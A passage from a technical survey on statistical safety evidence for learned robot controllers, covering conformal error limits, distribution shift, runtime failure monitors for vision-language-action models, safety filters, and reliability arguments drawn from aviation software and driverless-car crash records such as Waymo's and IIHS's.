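When too many sampled runs collide, Lin and Bansal retrain the network on simulated outcomes. At a required safety level of 99.99%, retraining enlarged the safe set by 2.3% for the cars and by 9.6% for a rocket landing. In a harder landing problem with forbidden zones, it produced a sizeable safe set at that level, where the original network had none.

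### Error limits for a learned world model

The learned world models in the previous section generate images. A latent world model instead compresses each camera image into a short list of numbers and predicts how the list will change when the robot acts. *Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) combines such a model with conformal limits in a planner called SLS². For a task in which two arms move a rope, the list has 12 numbers, or 24 when the change in each since the previous image is included.

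The planner works like this:

1. Engineers record many transitions and calculate the error e of each prediction, which is the actual next list minus the predicted one.
2. They estimate a matrix Σ that describes the usual size and direction of the errors, and score each error as r = eᵀΣ⁻¹e. An error scores highly if it is unusual for its direction.
3. For a plan of T steps with a tolerated risk δ, they take the conformal threshold at a risk of δ/T per step. The risks add up to at most δ over the whole plan.
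4. The planner surrounds its planned path with a tube that contains every state the remaining errors could produce. It accepts a plan only if the tube avoids the forbidden region and stays within the region where the calibration data lie.

The forbidden region is also learned, by a second network that classifies states as safe or unsafe. Conformal prediction sets that network's threshold from unsafe examples.

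Nath and colleagues tested the planner in about 35 simulated runs per task. The table gives the share of runs in which the robot obeyed the safety rule.

| Task and rule | With tubes | Rule applied without tubes | No rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-jointed arm, avoiding a range of joint angles | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Gripper carrying a cube, staying below 9 cm | 94% | 31% | 0% |
| Two arms moving a rope over an obstacle | 100% | 69% | 54% |

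The tubes clearly help with the cube and the rope, but the formal guarantee is weak. Nath and colleagues set the tolerated risk for the rope at 40%. Even if that risk covers a whole plan rather than each step, the theorem guarantees only a 60% chance of staying safe. Counting 35 safe runs out of 35 supports a higher safety rate, at least 92% with 95% confidence. The theorem also covers only a single plan of 10 steps, while the recorded rope episodes average about 80 steps.

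The theorem assumes that errors during planning are exchangeable with the calibration errors. This is doubtful because the calibration runs came from other controllers, and the planner chooses its own actions. Keeping the planner in familiar regions makes the assumption more plausible. However, a planner that searches for states the classifier rates as safe may find some that are unsafe.

The paper's appendix describes the calibration data as coming from the same runs used to train the model, although the main text calls the data held out. If the model was trained on those runs, its errors on them would be too small to represent its errors on new runs. In the hardware experiment, two robot arms moved a real rope using a version of the planner without tubes.

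Gaussian processes offer another kind of error limit. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts the error at each state x, with a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) that grows with distance from the measured states. Under certain assumptions, the true error e(x) satisfies

|e(x) − μ(x)| ≤ b·σ(x)

at every state at once, with a stated probability. This suits a proof that has to cover a whole region. The factor b depends on how irregular the error may be from one state to the next, and engineers have to assume a limit on that irregularity.

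### When new runs differ from the calibration runs

A limit calibrated in one hospital has no guaranteed coverage in another with shinier floors. This kind of distribution shift is the main objection to conformal guarantees. Lindemann and colleagues call it a major challenge because calibration data often come from simulators, which always differ from reality. They describe two ways to keep a guarantee for the next run despite the shift.

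Robust conformal prediction guarantees coverage for every distribution within a stated distance of the calibration distribution. The calculation is simplest when the distance is total variation, the largest difference in any event's probability between the two distributions. If the total variation is at most ε, coverage falls by at most ε. With 99 runs, an engineer who wants 95% coverage and allows for a distance of 3% takes the 98th score instead of the 95th.

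If the distance may be more than 5%, no number of calibration runs is enough, because more than one new run in 20 could involve something absent from calibration, such as a ramp. The calibration data place no limit on the errors in those runs.

It is also hard to know what distance to allow for, because engineers can't estimate the difference between two hospitals without data from the second. With enough of that data, they can recalibrate there.

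Reweighting can help when engineers know what has changed. Suppose 80 of 100 calibration runs took place on dry floors and 20 on wet ones, but half the runs at the new site will be on wet floors. Each calibration run receives the weight

probability of its conditions at the new site / probability in the calibration data

The weight is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for a dry run and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for a wet one. The formula in the survey by Lindemann and colleagues inverts this ratio. The threshold is the score at which the accumulated weight, added from the lowest score upward, reaches 95% of the total. The total includes the weight of the new run, whose score is treated as infinite. If the wet runs have the highest scores, the threshold rises from the fifth-highest score to the second-highest.

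Reweighting assumes that errors on a wet floor are distributed in the same way at both sites. It also fails if the calibration included no wet floors, because there is then nothing to reweight. For camera images, which have so many variables, the two probabilities are very hard to estimate. (Engineers can also update the limit while the robot runs, as the next section explains.)

### Verifying a camera system, then validating the model

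Both replies require engineers to describe the change in conditions. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, instead collect data under the new conditions and calculate how well the old model fits them. Their method has five steps:

1. Divide the robot's possible states into small tiles, and record many of the vision system's estimates in each tile.
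2. For each tile, calculate an exact confidence interval for the probability of each estimate. For example, the vision system might place the robot in the correct tile between 60% and 80% of the time.
3. Use the known controller and equations of motion to find which tiles the robot could enter next. The result, an interval Markov decision process, is a map of possible moves with a range of probabilities for each estimate.
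4. Give the map to a program called a probabilistic model checker. It finds the least favourable probabilities within the ranges and returns a lower bound, 1 − β, on the chance that a run meets the specification.
5. Record estimates under the new conditions, and calculate the probability that their true frequencies lie inside the old intervals.

The fifth step uses Bayesian inference with a uniform prior, which adds one to the count of every possible estimate. For example, if the vision system's five possible estimates occurred 0, 3, 7, 11 and 7 times, the totals are 1, 4, 8, 12 and 8. A computer draws many sets of frequencies from the posterior distribution defined by these totals. The tile's validation confidence is the share of these sets that fall inside the intervals.

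If 1 − γ is the confidence that the new conditions fit the whole map, the combined claim is

P[ P(a run under the new conditions is safe) ≥ 1 − β ] ≥ 1 − γ

The inner probability describes random variation between runs, and the outer one describes lack of knowledge about the new conditions. Earlier methods that verify vision systems this way assume that the conditions stay the same.

In the first case study, a simulated agent starts in one corner of a square area and uses noisy measurements to locate a target near the opposite corner. It must come within 2 units of the target in 100 steps without hitting a barricade. Peper and colleagues divided the area into 576 tiles and recorded 200 estimates in each. From ten starting positions, the model checker gave lower bounds of 69% to 84% on the chance of success.

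They then made 1,000 runs in each of several new environments. In four repetitions with unchanged conditions, every run succeeded, and the validation confidence was between 0.65 and 0.78. In ten environments with a constant error added to the estimates, success fell to between 2.5% and 50.5%, and the validation confidence was zero every time.

The separation is perfect, but the cases being separated are very different from each other. Peper and colleagues left out smaller shifts because they could not tell whether those environments still fitted the map. Engineers would also want to know about a change that lowers success from 100% to 80%, which would be harder to detect.

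The reported confidence also differs from the 1 − γ in the combined claim because it is the median over all tiles, so up to half the tiles have a lower value. Peper and colleagues chose the median because tiles with few data give unreliably low values, and they describe the minimum as the conservative choice. But the combined claim holds only if every tile fits at once, and the probability of that is usually below even the minimum. For example, two independent tiles with a confidence of 0.75 each have a joint confidence of 0.56.

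The intervals in the second step have a similar problem. The procedure allows up to a 5% risk of error in each tile, so it does not guarantee with 95% confidence that the intervals in all 576 tiles are correct. Exact intervals are usually wider than necessary, which partly offsets this.

Wider intervals make it easier for new conditions to fit the map, but they also add unfavourable cases that the model checker must consider, so the safety bound falls. Tile size also has a large effect, with a bound of 3.6% for tiles 1 unit wide and 99.98% for tiles half a unit wide. The paper does not explain why the second figure differs from the 69% to 84% obtained with tiles of the same size.

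The second case study is the mountain car, a standard control problem in which a weak car must rock back and forth in a valley to build up enough speed to climb out. One network estimates the car's position from a noisy image, and another controls the engine. With 1,008 tiles and 100 images per tile, the model checker computed a 99.91% chance that the car reaches the top within 200 steps.

That figure applies to two starting states, both close to the top with the car already moving at or near full speed, so it does not cover the difficult part of the task. Peper and colleagues name scale as the main limitation of their method, and they did not test this car under changed conditions.

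Simply counting successes can give a much stronger result when engineers can make full runs under the new conditions. In the first case study, 1,000 successes in 1,000 runs put the success rate above 99.4% with 99% confidence, while the map gave a lower bound of 58%. The combined method may be more useful when engineers can record camera estimates in a new building, for example by pushing the robot along the corridors by hand, but can't yet let it drive itself.

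## Confidence estimates and monitors while the robot runs

A bound calculated from sampled runs is the same for every new run of the same kind, even one in which the robot has just dropped the cup. A monitor is a program that estimates whether the current run is going wrong, updating its estimate from moment to moment. That estimate can trigger a stop, a call for help or a switch to a simpler controller.

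### Signals of uncertainty

Some VLA models choose actions much as a language model chooses words. At each step, OpenVLA produces seven tokens that set the arm's movement, its rotation and the gripper, and it calculates a probability for every value a token could take. A high probability means that the model strongly favored one action, but the task can still fail. After missing a grasp, for example, a model can assign an equally high probability to its next movement. Many newer models, such as π0.5, generate continuous movements and provide no such probabilities.

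Engineers can also query several separately trained networks, or one network several times, and measure how much the actions differ. Agreement is weak evidence that an action is right if the networks share a mistake, as with language models that check each other's work.

Valle and colleagues compared eight such signals with the experts' grades for the 908 successful runs by three VLA models on four simulated tasks. The results depended heavily on the model and the task. With π0, uncertainty based on token probabilities had a correlation of 0.60 with poor execution when the robot picked up objects, but −0.66 when it stacked them, meaning that the more confident stacking runs tended to be worse.

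Disagreement among four repeated queries was even less useful. In 6 of the 12 combinations of model and task, the queries gave identical actions, so there was no disagreement to measure. The extra queries also added about a second to each OpenVLA step, which normally takes 0.36 s.

Unsteady commands were a better signal. If aₜ is the command at step t, the size of aₜ − 2aₜ₋₁ + aₜ₋₂ measures how abruptly the motion changes. This measure correlated moderately or strongly with the grades in 8 of the 12 combinations. However, a robot that never moves gets a perfect score, which made some failed runs look confident. Poor but successful runs were also hard to tell from failures.

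A learned failure predictor is a separate network trained to recognise signs of failure, often from the VLA model's internal features. *VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes two approaches. Some predictors, such as SAFE, learn from both successful and failed runs, so someone has to collect failures. Others learn only from successful runs and flag anything unfamiliar, but they can wrongly flag a new instruction as a fault.

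### Calibration and ranking

A monitor is calibrated if the confidence it assigns to runs matches how often they succeed. For example, 80% of the runs given 80% confidence should succeed. To measure calibration error, researchers group runs by confidence and average the gap between confidence and success rate across the groups.

Ranking is a separate property, usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run received lower confidence than a randomly chosen successful one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

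A monitor can be well calibrated but unable to separate failing runs from successful ones, or the reverse. If a robot succeeds in 91% of its runs, a monitor that always outputs a 91% chance of success is perfectly calibrated, but its output doesn't help identify which runs will fail. A monitor that outputs a 2% chance of success for every failing run and 3% for every successful one separates them perfectly but is badly calibrated.

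The table shows this difference in Huang and colleagues' results for π0.5 on simulated tasks. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Poor calibration and poor separation both raise the score, so lower is better.

| Method | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC for failures |
|---|---|---|---|
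| Always output the average success rate | 0.017 | 0.094 | 0.500 |
| Linear predictor trained on successes and failures | 0.056 | 0.072 | 0.731 |
| DeepSVDD, trained on successes only | 0.057 | 0.096 | 0.571 |
| VLAConf | 0.062 | 0.068 | 0.876 |

The method with the lowest calibration error can't detect any failures, so calibration error alone provides very little support for a safety claim about the monitor.

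### VLAConf

VLAConf measures how closely a run resembles successful demonstrations:

1. At each step, it reads the VLA model's internal features and the state of the arm and gripper. The VLA model itself stays unchanged.
2. In training, every moment of every successful demonstration receives a random list of +1s and −1s, and a small network learns to predict the list.
3. Nobody can predict coin flips, so for a situation that occurred n times, the network's best answer is the average of n random lists. The squared entries of that average have an expected value of 1/n. A small output therefore indicates a familiar situation.
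4. VLAConf combines these scores over the run so far, for example by averaging them, and converts the result to a probability with a curve fitted to successful and failed runs.

The small network also receives the step number, because an open gripper is normal before a grasp but a bad sign after a lift. The method assumes that the robot is more likely to succeed in situations that resemble the demonstrations, which is plausible for a controller trained to imitate them.

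Huang and colleagues tested whether the estimates could be used to decide when to call for help. In 300 simulated runs, π0.5 succeeded 88.7% of the time alone. When an expert controller briefly took over in the 10% of runs with the highest estimated risk, success rose to 94.7%, which is about 18 fewer failures. With about as many takeovers at random, success was 89.7%. However, the researchers picked the risky runs after seeing each run in full, which a working robot can't do. More help also brought a smaller benefit, with 92.0% success when the expert took over in 30% of runs.

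The evidence from a physical arm is much weaker, although Huang and colleagues consider the signal informative there too. The last column below shows the score for always outputting the task's success rate.

| Task | Successes | VLAConf's Brier score | Brier score of a constant guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a cup on a table | 48 of 50 | 0.053 | 0.038 |
| Putting a toy duck in a cooker | 43 of 53 | 0.155 | 0.153 |
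| Folding a towel | 24 of 48 | 0.271 | 0.250 |

VLAConf did no better than the constant guess on any of the three tasks. The comparison is slightly unfair because the constant guess uses the exact success rate, which nobody knows beforehand, but guessing 50% for the towel task requires no prior knowledge. The paper doesn't report AUROC for these runs, so VLAConf may still have usefully ranked them by likelihood of success.

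VLAConf also scored well in simulation with altered lighting, cameras and layouts, but only after the researchers refitted the probability curve for each altered benchmark. Refitting requires labelled runs from the new setting, which a robot entering a new building does not have.

### CalVLA

Godwin (2026), in *CalVLA*, tried to make the VLA model's own token probabilities informative. He ran OpenVLA on 500 simulated task configurations, then paired moments from successful and failed runs of the same task at similar points in time. If c⁺ and c⁻ are the model's average token confidence in the successful and the failed run, training reduces

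[max(0, 0.2 − c⁺ + c⁻)]²

This penalty disappears once confidence in the successful run is higher by at least 0.2.

On 100 test configurations, the AUROC rose from 0.45 before training to 0.73 after, measured the same way both times. The original probabilities were therefore no better than chance at identifying failures. A simple linear predictor on the unmodified model's features reached 0.64. The trained model's best score was higher, at 0.74, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.01 to 0.20, so the comparison is inconclusive.

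The training also changed how the robot acted. Average success fell from 58% to 55%, which could be chance, but any earlier trials were run on what is now a different controller. The linear predictor does not change the controller, so I would choose it for a robot that had already been through physical trials. Godwin did not test calibration or alarms, and all the runs were in one simulated benchmark.

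### Predicting safety from camera images

A confidence estimate for the whole task may come too late to prevent a collision in the next second. In *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025) predict the chance that a robot will be safe a set number of frames ahead, using only recent camera images and the controller's commands. One of their designs computes this probability directly from the images. Another compresses the images, forecasts how the compressed version will change, and uses the forecast to predict whether the robot will be safe. They tested these designs on a simulated racing car, a simulated balancing pole and a small physical car. The designs with a separate forecasting step did better over long horizons.

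They then calculate an error limit with a conformal method:

1. Sort the predictions in a validation set into groups of equal size, from low to high.
2. Draw many random samples from each group, and compare the average predicted chance in each sample with the share that turned out safe.
3. Take a high-ranking difference, such as the 95th percentile, as the group's error limit.

If a group's average prediction is 90% and its limit is 4 points, the claim is that its true average lies between 86% and 94%. This claim concerns only the average, so some cars in the group may be in the middle of the track and others about to leave it. As with other conformal limits, the limit is valid only if new runs resemble the validation runs, and resampling can't reveal conditions missing from the data.

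Forecast images look different from real ones, so Mao and colleagues also adjust the safety judge during operation so that its answers are confident and consistent across altered copies of each image. They report that this greatly reduces false positives. Confident, consistent answers can still be wrong, so the judge's calibration should be checked after the adjustment.

### Safety filters

A safety filter checks every command the controller sends to the motors and changes those it calculates to be unsafe. The checks on generated plans described earlier, by contrast, mostly happen before the robot moves.

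Many filters enforce a barrier condition while changing the command as little as possible. For the delivery robot at distance d from the stop line and speed v, the condition in the earlier proof becomes

d − 0.5v ≥ 0.5d, or v ≤ d

If the robot is 0.8 m from the line and the controller requests 1.2 m/s, the filter reduces the command to 0.8 m/s. If the robot might also slip forward by up to D metres per update, the limit becomes v ≤ d − 2D, where d is the distance to the line. With D = 0.1 m, the filter allows 0.6 m/s.

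In *Neural Barriers*, Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2026) calculate such a margin during flight. A small network learns how wind or another disturbance pushes the robot off course. Conformal prediction then sets the margin from the network's recent errors, giving the newest the most weight. The filter assumes the worst disturbance within the margin. The margin starts wide and usually narrows as the network improves.

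In simulation, the researchers aimed for a margin that covered the true disturbance 60% of the time, because a higher target made the robot too cautious at first. When the network learned during the run, coverage was between 57% and 67%, though it fell short of the target for about the first ten seconds. The robot hit nothing in 60 trials, ten in each of six settings. A brief error moves the robot only slightly, so it need not cause a collision. If the trials were independent, they put the collision rate below about 5%. That is a much stronger result than 60% coverage suggests, but it applies only to those simulated disturbances. The researchers raised the target to 90% for flights of a real 38-gram quadrotor in a 7.6 m/s wind.

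### Margins that widen after errors

Adaptive conformal inference adjusts the limit after every prediction, so unlike split conformal prediction, it does not need new runs to resemble the old ones. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) applies it to a filter that switches between the normal controller and a learned backup.

At each step, a network scores the safety of the proposed command. The filter subtracts a margin from the score and switches to the backup if the result is too low. After the robot has moved, the filter calculates the score again from the new camera image. If the score has dropped by more than the margin, this counts as a miss. The margin is the level that a share 1 − αₜ of past drops stayed below, and αₜ changes by the rule

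αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − errₜ)

where errₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, α is the target miss rate, and λ sets the speed of adjustment. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.04, which widens the margin, and a step without a miss raises it by 0.01. Four good steps cancel one miss, so the long-run miss rate settles at one in five.

This holds however the conditions change, but only on average. With these settings and a starting value of 0.2, the theorem guarantees that the miss rate over T steps is within 17/T of the target. That is between 18.3% and 21.7% over 1,000 steps, and between 3% and 37% over 100 steps. Over the first ten steps, the bound is too loose to guarantee anything.

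The theorem also doesn't guarantee anything about a particular moment. After about 80 steps without a miss, the margin shrinks to zero, and the rule then permits about 25 misses in a row, or two and a half seconds at ten steps per second, before it forces a switch to the backup. If a robot passes a person in 20 of every 1,000 steps, the filter could miss at all 20 and still meet its target.

A miss is also different from an accident. The filter compares two scores from the same learned function, so it can't detect a danger that neither score reflects. Huriot and colleagues call their guarantee soft and do not claim that the backup is safe.

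The results for a simulated driving task are the number of steps on which the learned score was unsafe and the number of goals the car reached, averaged over 25 runs of 1,000 steps each.

| Controller | Unsafe steps | Steps under the backup | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 287.2 | None | 5.92 |
| Filter with a fixed threshold | 140.1 | 435.0 | 1.16 |
| Adaptive filter, α = 0.1 | 19.9 | 463.4 | 0.80 |

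The adaptive filter clearly improves on the fixed one by this measure. But few customers would accept the car as a working robot, because it spent almost half its time under backup control and averaged less than one goal per run.

### The monitor in a safety claim

Suppose a robot fails in 50 of 1,000 test runs, or 5%, and its monitor misses 5 of the 50 failures. The estimated rate of unnoticed failures is

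failure rate × miss rate = 5% × 10% = 0.5%

Fifty failures is a small sample, however, so the exact 95% interval for the miss rate runs from 3% to 22%. At a 22% miss rate, 5% × 22% = 1.1% of runs would fail unnoticed. The 5% failure rate is also uncertain. Estimating the rate of unnoticed failures directly from the 5 in 1,000 runs accounts for both uncertainties and gives an upper limit of 1.2%.

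An engineer must choose the alarm threshold before this test. Making the monitor more sensitive afterwards would reduce the misses but increase false alarms. If the monitor also stops 10% of the 950 good runs, it produces 95 false alarms and 45 real ones, and people may start to ignore it.

The calculation counts every noticed failure as harmless, which is true only if a safe fallback exists and there is time to use it. If the fallback works after 90% of the correct alarms, the rate of failures that nothing prevents is

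5% × (10% + 90% × 10%) = 0.95%

instead of 0.5%. If it never works, the rate is still 5%, however good the monitor.

An alarm 0.4 s before a collision is too late for the mobile robot from the braking example, which needs 0.71 m to stop from 1.5 m/s and would be only 0.6 m from the obstacle. The time taken to compute a confidence estimate delays the alarm further. In tests by Huang and colleagues, ConfidenceVLA, an earlier method that queries a VLA model with several rewordings of the instruction, took 0.71 s per estimate, during which this robot would travel more than a metre. VLAConf took 0.065 s, or about 10 cm of travel. Stopping is also unsafe for some robots, such as a quadrotor, which falls if it cuts its motors.

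The miss rate also applies only to the kinds of failure in the test. A monitor that uses the same camera as the controller may fail when sunlight blinds that camera, so a separate range or force sensor could help more than a better network. To measure the miss rate, engineers have to record the monitor's alarms without acting on them, because if an alarm stops the robot, they can't tell whether the run would have failed. For dangerous failures, they can do this only in simulation or with other protection in place.

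## Records from robots and vehicles in operation

Robots in service produce evidence every working day under the conditions a safety claim has to cover, including floors, people and weather. But dangerous failures are rare, so collecting enough evidence takes a long time, and the developer has often changed the controller by then.

### A hundred thousand years of testing

The best-known target for very high reliability comes from civil aviation, where a critical system should have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this target is not excessive. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one catastrophic failure of a given critical system over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems.

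Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, argued that no practical test can show that software meets such a target. At one failure per billion hours, a single unit would run for about 114,000 years on average before its first failure. Testing 10,000 units at once would shorten the wait to about 11 years, but one failure gives only a rough estimate of the rate. Showing that the software meets the target with 95% confidence takes about three billion failure-free hours.

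Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment to extrapolate how a program's reliability improves when each fault is repaired as it appears. One program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to reach their target (a one-in-a-billion chance of failure in a ten-hour mission), and finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years.

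Faults that cause frequent failures are found first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves reliability less. In a command and control system described by Littlewood and Strigini, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the average time between failures grew less than fourfold.

Butler and Finelli found one exception, for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If a program makes one decision a day and each test lasts a tenth of a second, the expected test time drops to 1.3 years. The exception doesn't apply to a robot controller that issues ten commands a second.

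### Even odds

Suppose a robot has worked for t₀ hours without a failure, and it fails at some constant but unknown rate λ. The probability of such a record is e^(−λt₀). Littlewood and Strigini imagine an assessor who begins with almost no knowledge and treats every value of λ as equally plausible. After seeing the record, her beliefs about λ have the density t₀e^(−λt₀). To find the chance that the robot survives another t hours, she averages e^(−λt) over those beliefs:

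P(no failure in the next t hours) = ∫ e^(−λt) · t₀e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀/(t₀ + t)

where the integral runs over all positive rates. With t = t₀ the answer is one half. A robot with 1,000 clean hours has a 91% chance of surviving another 100 hours, even odds of surviving another 1,000 and a 9% chance of surviving another 10,000. For even odds of surviving a billion hours, she would first have to observe a billion hours without failure.

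One objection to this way of representing ignorance is that it puts most of the weight on absurdly high failure rates. A common alternative weights each rate λ in proportion to 1/√λ, which raises the even odds to 71% and reduces the failure-free hours needed from a billion to 333 million. Littlewood and Strigini accept that the starting beliefs are open to dispute, but changing them does not close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

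Some products build up very long records because many copies are in use. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches, which, before the large outage of 15 January 1990, reportedly met a requirement of at most three minutes of downtime a year.

### 275 million miles

Cars are easier to assess than aircraft software because human drivers set a much lower standard. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they meet it. In 2013 crashes killed 32,719 people in the United States over nearly 3 trillion miles, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. For 95% confidence, the zero-failure bound from physical trials, with miles in place of trials, requires a clean record of

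n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years, or about 275 million miles without a death, to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. One death during the test would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the fleet would have to keep driving until about 96 people had died. At the human death rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles and 400 years.

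Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths in the same statistics, so under 4 million miles without an injury would be enough. Answering a question about injuries therefore takes far fewer miles than answering the same question about deaths.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

An assessor usually knows something about a vehicle's safety before the road test begins. A full Bayesian prior could include this knowledge, but it also requires a probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody has grounds for assigning them all. If the test records no failures, the invented parts of the prior can determine the estimated failure rate.

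Conservative Bayesian inference does not require the assessor to specify a complete prior distribution for the failure rate. In the version in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), she states her confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε. She also states the lowest rate that current vehicles could achieve even with perfect software, since a tyre could still burst, for example. Infinitely many prior distributions are consistent with these two statements. The method finds the one that gives the least confidence in the safety claim, and the assessor reports that confidence.

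Say the claim is that the failure rate is at most p, and the cars have driven n miles without a failure. The least favourable beliefs put probability θ on a rate of exactly ε and the rest on a rate just above p. In other words, the car is either barely as good as its goal or barely too dangerous, which are the two cases that clean miles have most trouble telling apart. Bayes' theorem then gives

confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

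Let p be the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and ε a hundredth of it. With θ = 90%, the odds that the car is safe start at 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1. The clean miles multiply the odds by e^((p − ε)n), so

n = ln(19/9)/(p − ε) ≈ 69 million miles

| Confidence in the goal before road testing | Clean miles needed for 95% confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
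| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

The saving is real only if the assessor can justify her 90% confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest asking what fraction of similar systems, developed and checked in a similar way, met their goals. Littlewood and Strigini's formula says that, for an assessor with no other knowledge, the chance of success after n successes in n attempts is (n + 1)/(n + 2). To justify 90%, she would need eight earlier products that all met the goal, each with a record long enough to prove it. Few makers of robots with learned controllers could produce such a history. Zhao and colleagues are more hopeful about a separate safety subsystem, such as one that brings the vehicle to a stop, because the subsystem can be simple enough for conventional verification.

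The method also requires far more miles after a failure. With θ = 90% and a floor of 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, one death raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. The least favourable beliefs now put the good car's death rate at the floor, where a death is almost impossible, so the death counts as strong evidence that the car is bad. If the floor is 10⁻¹² instead, the requirement drops to about 920 million miles. The choice of floor therefore matters a great deal after a failure, though hardly anyone would have thought to argue about it.

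### Waymo's record

The longest detailed record of a driverless fleet comes from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. On its safety data page, Waymo compares the number of crashes its cars had with the number expected if human drivers had covered the same distance in the same areas.

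| Worst outcome of the crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

(The counts follow from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals here treat the crashes as independent and the human benchmark as exact.)

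The reduction varies by type of crash. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 404. There were 7 injury crashes with pedestrians instead of 93, and 9 with cyclists instead of 65. The smallest percentage reduction was in rear-end crashes, with 88 instead of 169. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so these include cases where another driver hit a Waymo car from behind.

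Chance can't explain differences of this size, so the argument is about the benchmark. Waymo builds it from police reports and mileage estimates for ordinary streets, leaving out freeways. Several choices affect the result:

- **Unreported crashes.** Waymo assumes that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes and raises the benchmark accordingly. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The other two outcomes have no correction, which probably works against Waymo.
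- **Crashes or vehicles.** A collision between two human drivers is one crash but involves two vehicles. Waymo counts vehicles on both sides of the comparison. Counting crashes for the humans and vehicles for Waymo would cut the benchmark almost in half.
- **Location.** Dense districts have more crashes, so Waymo gives each part of a city a weight that matches how much its cars drive there. It has no mileage data by time of day and can't make the same adjustment for night driving.
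- **Which humans.** The benchmark covers all drivers, including drunk ones and those in old cars. A study of insurance claims led by Swiss Re, which Waymo cites, compared 25 million Waymo miles with newer cars only and still found 90% fewer bodily injury claims.

The count of serious crashes needs care because it is so small. Waymo uses police reports to determine whether a crash was serious, and records the outcome as unknown when it can't obtain a report in time. If three of the crashes with unknown outcomes turned out to be serious, the reduction would be 90% instead of 95%.

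Waymo gives no separate comparison for deaths because it considers its mileage too low for one. The fleet has now driven almost exactly the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but their figure applies only to a record with no deaths, and their national death rate includes freeways and country roads. Waymo also points to a simulation of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. That is encouraging, but reconstructing human crashes can't reveal kinds of crash that only a machine would cause.

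Waymo's researchers have published earlier comparisons in a peer-reviewed journal, the most recent covering 56.7 million miles. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reports an 85% reduction in serious injuries in that study. The newer figures use the same methods, and Waymo publishes the data behind them, so outsiders can repeat the calculation, although they have to trust the mileage Waymo reports.

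### Crashes without miles

The most useful independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) draws on the crash reports that companies had to file with the federal government from 2021 to 2024. After removing duplicates and incidents that were not crashes, the researchers had 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged. They kept the 22% that they judged an ordinary driver would have reported to the police.

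Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes, 68% fewer than human drivers. The 95% interval for this reduction is roughly 59% to 75%, counting only sampling error. The researchers' judgements about what a person would report add some uncertainty. The reduction for injury crashes was 81%, close to Waymo's own figure.

The two sources appear to differ much more in San Francisco, where IIHS found 35% fewer reportable crashes and Waymo now claims 90% fewer injury crashes. They measure different outcomes over different periods, and Waymo's weighting by district may raise the human benchmark there. A single percentage for how much safer the cars are is therefore ambiguous unless its source and the type of crash are given. In Austin, IIHS found 4% more crashes than for human drivers, but the sample was small.

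The IIHS researchers also criticise the federal data because companies must report crashes but not miles. Only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. The data also include 50 reportable crashes for Cruise, 10 for Zoox and 10 for other companies, but without mileage IIHS could not calculate crash rates, so these counts don't show how safe the vehicles are.

Safety records for robots in factories, warehouses and hospitals also need a denominator, and miles are usually the wrong one. Suppose a supplier's delivery robots have operated for 100,000 hours without an injury. The 95% upper confidence bound on the injury rate is then one in about 33,000 hours. If the robots spent all but 5,000 of those hours in empty corridors at night, only the 5,000 hours are evidence of how safe they are around people, and the bound rises to one in about 1,700 hours. The second figure is the relevant one for a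 hospital that wants to use the robots during visiting hours.

Production hours are even less informative for a robot arm behind a fence, because people are mainly at risk when they go inside to repair or reprogram it. It would be more useful to report injuries per entry or per hour spent inside. For a humanoid, the supplier should record falls, hours spent walking near people, and how often an attendant stepped in. Interventions matter because an absence of injuries may be mostly due to alert attendants.

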